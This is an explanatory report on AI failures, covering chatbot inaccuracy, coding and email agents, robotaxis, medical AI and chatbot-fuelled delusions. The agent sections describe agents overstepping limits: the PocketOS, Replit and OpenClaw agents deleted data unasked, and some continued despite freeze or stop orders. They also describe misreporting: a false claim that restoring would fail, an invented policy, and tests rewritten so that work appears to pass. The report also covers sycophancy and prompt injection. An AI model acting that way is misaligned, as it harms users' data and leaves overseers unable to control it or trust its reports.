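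For ten weeks, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, ranging from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

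Publishing a correction doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after the charity wrote about them.

Asking a chatbot the same question again helps only if its errors vary from one attempt to the next. If it has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong each time, a user who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less than 3% of the time. If it gets the same 10% of questions wrong every time, asking again would only make the user more confident in a false answer. The Arizona deadline looks like this second kind of error, and because five models made it, switching to another chatbot would probably not have helped.

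ISD asked each question only once, so its test can't distinguish the two cases. Saturn's five runs and Full Fact's daily repetition are better for this, although repetition leaves time and money for fewer questions.

Products can also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that around February 2, 2026, Google began replacing some written answers with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions. On October 20, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now had voting information compiled with state and local officials. ISD's June results for GPT-5.5 may therefore understate how well ChatGPT answered voters' questions by election day.

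### Does Google give 26 million wrong answers an hour?

The most widely repeated number from Oumi's test is a total that Oumi didn't measure. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If half of them produce an AI summary, and 9% of the summaries are wrong, the calculation is:

5 trillion × 0.5 × 0.09 = 225 billion wrong answers a year

*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. The Times reported tens of millions an hour. Digital Today reported tens of millions a day from the same test, roughly a tenth as many.

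The multiplication is correct, but it shouldn't use the 9%, which is the error rate on SimpleQA. That test's questions were chosen partly because a model had failed them. Many real searches are for a website, a shop's opening hours or tomorrow's weather, and few are for facts like the date a cellist joined a hall of fame. If 3% of the summaries people see are wrong, the total falls to 8.6 million an hour. At 1%, it is 2.9 million. Oumi's data doesn't show which of these rates is closest to the real one.

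The real rate could also be higher than 9% for some searches. People ask about events that happened this morning, misremember names and build mistakes into their questions, all of which made chatbots less accurate in the other tests. In late 2025, a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google stated in its summary that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. Oumi also marked only the requested fact, so a summary with the right date and a false detail counted as correct.

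Even an accurate total would count an error about a museum's opening year the same as an error about a drug dose. A random sample of real searches would give a more useful figure if people checked the summaries and recorded what was at stake in each. Google is in the best position to draw that sample because it has the searches.

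## What goes wrong when AI agents act on files, accounts and money?

A chatbot that gives the wrong voting deadline does harm only if somebody relies on it, but an agent can cause harm directly by running commands, sending messages or spending money, often before anyone has checked what it is doing.

### How an agent works

An agent contains the same kind of model as a chatbot, plus software that turns the model's output into actions. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. The model writes a plan and then a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model writes the next call, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead. A long task can take hundreds of rounds,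 so even a small chance of error in each round can make an error likely over the whole task.

The model only produces text. The software acts on that text with whatever passwords, keys and saved payment cards it has, and these permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. A user asked OpenAI's Operator only to find eggs, but it spent $31 buying them because it could charge his card through the delivery service Instacart. It would have stopped at the checkout page if it had no way to pay, and could have spent much more if it had access to a company's purchasing account.

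### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a test copy that is supposed to be separate from the live system (production). Another company, Railway, hosted the data.

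The founder of PocketOS gave his account in a long post the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway gave its own some days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). They agree on most of the sequence:

1. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, roughly the equivalent of a hard disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
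2. It needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
3. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account, including the power to delete volumes.
4. The agent sent one delete command. On Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their data, a deletion took effect only after 48 hours and users could cancel it. The route for programs had no such delay and asked for no confirmation.
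5. The volume held production data, and the backups stored with it disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

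Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane announced on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that the command had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Wang and colleagues use the deleted backups as an example of an action that destroys the means of reversing it. This description turned out to be wrong, although it matched how things looked to Crane over the weekend.

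Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted, but Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including some limited to a single project and environment. He admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging presumably couldn't have deleted the production volume. But none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab describes is limited by type of action, so a token for managing the live site's domains could apparently still have deleted the site's data.

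When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This fits what happened, but a model generates such an explanation afterwards, as it does any other text, so it isn't a log of what caused the action. The agent also listed the rules it had broken. One prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The intention behind the rule was clear enough, but whoever wrote it had not thought of deleting a Railway volume, which isn't a git command.

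### Instructions that did not hold

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data.

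The false report could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin said he should have challenged what the agent told him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would have protected Lemkin's data even from an agent that ignored the freeze.

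In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw lost an instruction from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who had connected it to her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her request that it suggest what to archive or delete and take no action until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her much larger real inbox filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at once. The software compressed the earlier text to make room, and by Yue's account her instruction disappeared in the process.

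The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to shut down the program. Accounts of the damage vary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says the agent tried to delete her emails, while Wang and colleagues say more than 200 were lost and could not be recovered. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had saved a rule to get her approval first. That may help, but the rule is another written instruction like the one that had already failed.

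### Was it the agent or the access?

Companies often blame the agent's permissions in these cases. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a service, which then went down. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but the agent was working with an engineer's permissions and nobody else had to sign off.

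Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers got in touch about it. In its public reply, Amazon also denies that a second event affected AWS, but the Financial Times had quoted the company as saying that "both instances" were user error. Most likely, there was a second incident, but it didn't affect a service that customers use.

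Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have caused the same outage. But access doesn't explain why the agent used deletion to fix a problem, and Amazon doesn't address that in its statement. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation based on access. Its response does fit that explanation, since it now requires a second person to review access to production.

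People can easily blame an AI agent for an ordinary accident, as happened in Sweden. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the whole edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated and found that human error and a failed backup were the cause, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

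### What users can see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident can have more than one. They counted an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved at each step, and as high autonomy if the agent worked alone between check-ins. About 35% were high autonomy.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
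| Unclear role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or whom it speaks for | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
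| Undetected failure | Nobody notices the error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention | Someone tries to stop it or take over, and can't | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role over time | 43 | 13 |
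| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose carries over to another | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it too much | 49 | 5 |

Chatbots and agents have the same types of failure, but greater autonomy changes the form each one takes. A chatbot user reads each answer before acting on it, while an agent may complete dozens of actions before the user sees a result.

This makes it harder to see a mistake in progress. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a computer desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. It also makes the agent harder to stop. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to shut it off. Some actions can't be undone. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing temporary files for one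 project, deleted an entire section of a user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Failures that people saw too late to stop show the clearest contrast in the table, with 54 cases at high autonomy and six at low. This is partly because high autonomy is defined as the agent acting while nobody is checking. The collection is also broad, and includes Alexa speakers, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed around 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing categories.

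Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure but doesn't prevent it. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to, because its categories are broad. Apple's premature darts notification and the PocketOS deletion both count as "no timely intervention", though the deletion was much more harmful. Keeping a person involved at each step can still be worthwhile if it means that a mistake results in a bad suggestion instead of a deleted database.

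### Faults outside the model

Deleted databases make the news, but most failures in working AI systems are probably duller. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, examined 150 incidents in systems that combine a model with search, tools or other components. They took 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies, which stay anonymous. They divided them by where the fault began:

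- Retrieval, 25.3%. The search step gives the model irrelevant or outdated documents.
- Generation, 20.7%. The model writes something false or in the wrong format, often because it received poor documents.
- Tools, 19.3%. An outside service responds slowly, changes its format or allows more access than it should.
- Orchestration, 18.7%. The software that runs the loop gets stuck or loses track of tasks.
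- Integration, 16.0%. Data changes as it passes from one component to another.

Nearly four-fifths of the faults therefore began outside the text the model wrote. The sample is biased towards this result, because Paul and Nandy accepted only systems with at least two interacting components, and open-source bug trackers mostly record software faults. But the result still shows how much can go wrong around a model that is working normally.

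At one company, a scheduled job changed how the system indexed its documents but not how it indexed users' questions. The search step kept returning documents, most of them presumably useless, and the model turned them into fluent answers for nine days before a user complained. In another case, an agent system received a garbled response from a tool and kept retrying over a weekend, which cost $2,400. No single action was harmful, and a spending limit would have stopped the retries.

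About half of the incidents were silent, meaning the system kept running and passed its automatic checks while producing wrong results. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

Paul and Nandy also built a six-part test system and deliberately introduced faults. Circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated failures, reduced the average number of components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent faults. These results come from one laboratory system with small, older models and faults the researchers had chosen, so live systems would probably benefit less. At least one of the study's examples is also doubtful. It attributes lost search results to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but those values are equal in the standard number format of both programming languages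 involved.

### Cut corners, false reports and drift

An agent can also cut corners to finish a task. For example, if a programmer asks it to make a failing test pass, it can rewrite the test instead of fixing the code, then report success. The result looks finished, so the user has little reason to check it.

Agents can also tell people things that are wrong, as Lemkin found. Crane recalls that in December 2025 a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and immediately ran more commands. A member of Cursor's staff admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Cursor's customer support agent, which answered as "Sam", attributed a login bug to a one-device policy. According to Wang and colleagues, no such policy existed, but customers took the message as official, and some reportedly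 cancelled their subscriptions.

Some agents move away from their goal so gradually that no single step looks like a failure. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give away stock. It set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. A minimum price in the payment software would have limited the losses, but it wouldn't have prevented purchases such as the fish.

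### What permissions, confirmations and backups miss

In most of these cases, the user had told the agent not to do the harmful thing. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the limits have to be in the systems an agent connects to. The cases support this. A model can misread or lose an instruction, but it can't use access it doesn't have.

Narrow permissions are the most dependable safeguard for this reason. Yue wanted only suggestions, so read-only access to her inbox would have been enough. Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can gain through prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the agent in material it reads. But restricting the access a user deliberately gives the agent isn't enough, because the agent may also be able to use any password stored where it can read it. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file.

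Limiting an agent's permissions also doesn't prevent mistakes in the work it is supposed to do. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went online with this flaw. Writing login checks was the agent's job, and removing its permission to write them would have made it useless.

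Requiring confirmation before an irreversible step closes some of this gap. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. This would have interrupted the PocketOS deletion but might not have prevented it. If the request had described the target as a staging volume, as the agent later did, a busy engineer could well have approved it. The request would have needed to show, from Railway's own records, that the volume held live data. Confirmations also work only if somebody has marked the step as dangerous in advance. Asking about every step would remove most of the reason for using an agent, and people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day tend to stop reading them.

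Backups help after everything else has failed, if the agent can't delete them along with the original and somebody has tested them. TV4's backups failed even though no agent was involved. Even a good backup is missing whatever changed after it was made, which for PocketOS would have been three months of bookings.

A delayed deletion avoids that loss, because the data stays as it was until the delay runs out. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to commands from programs as well. Crane noticed the deletion almost at once, so this would have saved his weekend. A delay helps less when nobody opens the file for a month. Neither a delay nor a backup can make data private again once it has been exposed, as 18,697 user records were in one of the applications with Lovable's faulty login check.

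## How do AI systems fail on the road and in medical devices?

A driverless taxi works much like a software agent, repeatedly observing and acting, but its actions are steering and braking, and restoring a backup can't undo a collision. These cars are easier to judge than most AI products because crashes must be reported and the results can be compared with those of human drivers. Evidence on medical devices ranges from a single allegation to a very large trial.

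### From sensors to steering

The software in a driverless car repeats three steps many times a second:

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Trained models turn the readings into a list of objects, with the position, speed and type of each.
2. Prediction. The software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds.
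3. Planning. It compares possible paths for the car, picks one, and sends commands to the steering and brakes.

Some developers merge these steps into one network, but the division still helps locate a fault. Each step relies on the one before, so an early mistake can cause errors in every later step.

In April 2025, an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon company, crashed in Las Vegas after its software wrongly predicted another car's movement. The other car crept out of a driveway towards the road and then stopped. The software detected the car but predicted, with too much confidence, that it would continue into the robotaxi's lane. It planned a path based on that prediction and could not correct it in time to avoid a collision. Nobody was hurt. Zoox described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),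 the US road safety regulator.

### Where the recent failures began

On April 20, 2026, an empty car from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek. The failure was in planning rather than sensing, since the software detected the hazard but didn't stop the car.

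The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still working on a final fix when it filed the recall in May.

The construction-zone failures involved both sensing and planning. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into closed freeway sections once on April 11 and five times on April 19, because the software had not recognised the closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until safeguards were in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these entries to the software failing to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries.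 Waymo suspended freeway trips again and resumed them in late June with new software.

Zoox traced its robotaxis' unnecessary line crossings to several causes. In August 2025, one of the robotaxis made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. The company then searched its records and found 62 such crossings at or near intersections, none of which led to a collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists mislabelled double-parked vehicles, a sensing error, as well as unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic, both planning errors.

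Two other Zoox recalls concern sensing alone. In June 2026, a car drove into a fire scene because its software did not respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare fault in which a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and start moving. The danger was realistic, since a car from Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, had dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

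The failure in Austin is harder to classify. Early on March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in the city's nightlife district. A Waymo car on its way to a passenger stopped across a street and blocked an ambulance responding to the shooting. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that both Waymo and emergency officials confirmed this. The ambulance took another route, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported no significant effect on the response. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026) records that an officer reached Waymo through the car's speaker system and the car then moved into a parking garage.

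The Austin Chronicle describes a second blockage minutes later at a nearby intersection, where four or five Waymos stood with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the Waymos through, but the cars moved only after responders contacted the company's remote staff. City officials were referring to the first blockage when they said that patient care had not suffered.

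Austin police have noticed since 2023 that driverless cars follow traffic lights more reliably than they follow officers' gestures. The software may misread the gesture, or it may read it correctly but give the light priority. Waymo gave officials a confidential account of one night's events, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

### How unusual were these situations?

Waymo's driverless mileage in its five main cities passed 220 million by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and reached 271.3 million by the end of June. The flood and the 13 construction-zone entries all happened in those three months, when the cars covered about 50 million miles. The failures were rare per mile, but most driving involves no floods, fires or mass shootings, so that rate doesn't show how well the cars handle road closures. Measuring that would require knowing how many closures they met and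 how many they handled correctly.

School buses are a clear exception, because they are on the road every school day. Austin's school district issued at least 25 citations to Waymo cars for illegally passing stopped buses and complained that Waymo's software updates had not ended the violations. The defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is again mostly a planning failure. Cars stopped, or began to stop, for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Zoox's 62 line crossings also happened near ordinary intersections.

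### Injury crashes per million miles

The latest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo and covers all 271.3 million miles. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, regardless of fault. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The difference is larger for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, with about three compared to the 58 expected at the human rate.

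Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires. For the human crash rate, it uses police records and traffic estimates from the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

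The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 159 qualified, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no driver.

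| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The close agreement is partly luck, since the two studies count different things. In seven of the 64 crashes, nobody recorded how serious any injuries were. Counting such crashes as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers lowers the IIHS reduction to about 75%. The reduction for crashes of all kinds is 68%. The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, but they rely on the company's mileage figures and its descriptions of its own crashes.

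### Objections to the human baseline

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average driver far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a service safe. A stricter comparison is difficult because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used drivers of recent car models as a second baseline. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than this group. That is a harder test, but people with newer cars aren't necessarily better drivers.

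The choice of streets matters even more. In San Francisco, Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this fivefold difference. Most of the rest is presumably geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the busy districts its cars serve. Waymo's method is probably fairer here, but it also makes its cars look safer. Even in the least favourable comparison, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47% lower than the IIHS baseline.

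Robotaxis also travel empty much of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless and human crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved a notable injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars therefore make robotaxis look safer than their driving alone would, but they can't explain the whole reduction in injuries. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less common.

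The evidence so far is against another suspicion, that robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars, although chance could account for that difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

The trend is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US incidents involving automated vehicles fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, while mileage more than tripled. But in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions, which would have lowered the rate even if the cars had not improved.

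No comparison yet covers deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in only about six fatal crashes over Waymo's entire mileage.

### How a safer car can fail where a person would not

An average gives the most weight to whatever happens most often. People crash mainly through ordinary lapses, such as looking at a phone or misjudging a gap, and software that can't get drunk or bored can avoid many of these. But it can still respond badly to a flooded road or a police officer's wave, because avoiding ordinary lapses doesn't make it good at handling unusual situations. Some people drive into floodwater every year too, but most drivers would understand a firefighter waving them through a red light.

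Such failures barely affect the injury rate. If the flood and all 13 construction-zone entries had each injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen from about 180 injury crashes to about 195, and its advantage over human drivers would have slipped from 82% to 81%. None of them injured anyone, and the freeway entries would not have counted anyway, because both comparisons exclude freeways. Blocking an ambulance doesn't count either, because it isn't a crash.

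Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants people to judge robotaxis by data from millions of miles rather than one viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is sound advice for judging whether robotaxis injure fewer people, but finding the failures that crash rates miss still requires videos and incident reports.

Cars that share software can also repeat each other's errors. When one person misreads a closure sign, the next driver may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars made much the same mistake five times in one day in Phoenix and seven times in one day in the Bay Area. Shared software lets repairs spread just as fast, and Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the accident.

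### When the driver is the safeguard

Most people who own a car with automated steering have driver assistance, not a driverless car. Systems such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. If the software fails to stop for a flooded road, the driver is supposed to brake. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that monotonous supervision wears down attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

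NHTSA reached a similar conclusion when it closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, after reviewing hundreds of crashes. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. On this view, the product was at fault as well as the drivers, because Tesla could have foreseen the misuse.

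Individual cases are harder to judge. Atherton lists a fatal crash at a home in Texas. The Tesla's driver reportedly said afterward that a driver-assistance mode had been on. Investigators have to check a statement like that against the car's data, since a driver may be mistaken or have a reason to blame the software. Waymo's low injury rate can't be used to judge this crash, because it describes different cars with different software and nobody at the wheel.

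### An allegation and a trial in medicine

Surgical navigation also leaves the decisions to a person. The system shows a surgeon an instrument's position on a scan of the patient's body. If that position is wrong, a skilled surgeon can cut or push in the wrong place while apparently doing everything right.

Atherton's roundup includes an allegation that the AI-enabled TruDi Navigation System contributed to a patient's stroke in May 2023 during a sinuplasty, an operation that widens the sinus openings. To test the allegation, investigators would need to know what the screen showed, where the instrument was, and whether the AI component caused any mismatch. To show that the AI had made sinus surgery more dangerous, they would also need to count strokes and operations with and without it.

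Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, published in The Lancet. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

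Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. Screening missed these cancers or they grew too quickly for it to catch, so their rate matters more to patients than the detection rate does.

These figures imply that the AI group had about 29% more cancers found at screening and about 18% more cancers overall. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others may never have caused illness, in which case the women received treatment they didn't need. Only longer follow-up can distinguish the two.

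The trial is still far better evidence than most AI products have. It randomly assigned women to the AI or to current practice, counted false alarms as well as successes, and followed the women long enough for missed cancers to appear. Robotaxi companies can't easily copy the random assignment, because they choose their own streets and weather, but they could publish better data. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and place, with one clear record per crash. Only Waymo now publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison, so nobody outside Zoox can tell whether 62 line crossings is high for the distance its cars drove.

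Even a trial this large can miss a rare fault. Each group had about 53,000 women, so a fault that harmed one woman in 50,000 would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of not appearing in the AI group. Clinics that adopt the software therefore have to keep counting the cancers it misses.

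## How can a conversation with a chatbot harm its user?

A person can talk to a chatbot alone every night for months without anyone else seeing the replies, whereas a radiologist who uses AI works with colleagues and records. One reply that agrees with a strange idea may do little damage, but hundreds can help build a delusion. Users and families also blame chatbots for encouraging self-harm, creating emotional dependence and posing as people or doctors.

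### The harms on record

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages and expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Many participants came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories, so the logs are good evidence of how these conversations go but not of how common they are.

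Most of the other cases come from lawsuits. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

The case that got furthest in court was against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The parties then settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records published by an app maker, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of October 25, 2026.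 So no court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths.

Pennsylvania's suit against the same company also rests on allegations, but a state investigator had the conversation himself. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), he searched Character.AI for psychiatry and chose "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked about a Pennsylvania licence, it claimed to have one and gave an invalid number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

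White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that a month after the state sued, characters on five other sites, including Replika and Nomi.AI, also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. In some of these tests the reporter first had to write a description of a doctor, so the chatbot was partly playing a role on request. That is less alarming than Emilie, which any visitor could find ready-made.

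Emotional dependence is harder to document because there is no single event to report. In the 19 users' logs, declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more likely to prompt them.

### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest, probably contributes to several of these harms. Developers can cause it unintentionally. After the first stage of training, they typically ask human raters which of two answers is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. If raters choose the agreeable answer a little too often, this process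 trains the chatbot to agree with users.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias grows. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training.) Take the simplest case, in which every reply that endorses a user's false belief gets one score and every reply that corrects it gets another. Their result then reduces to:

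odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^β

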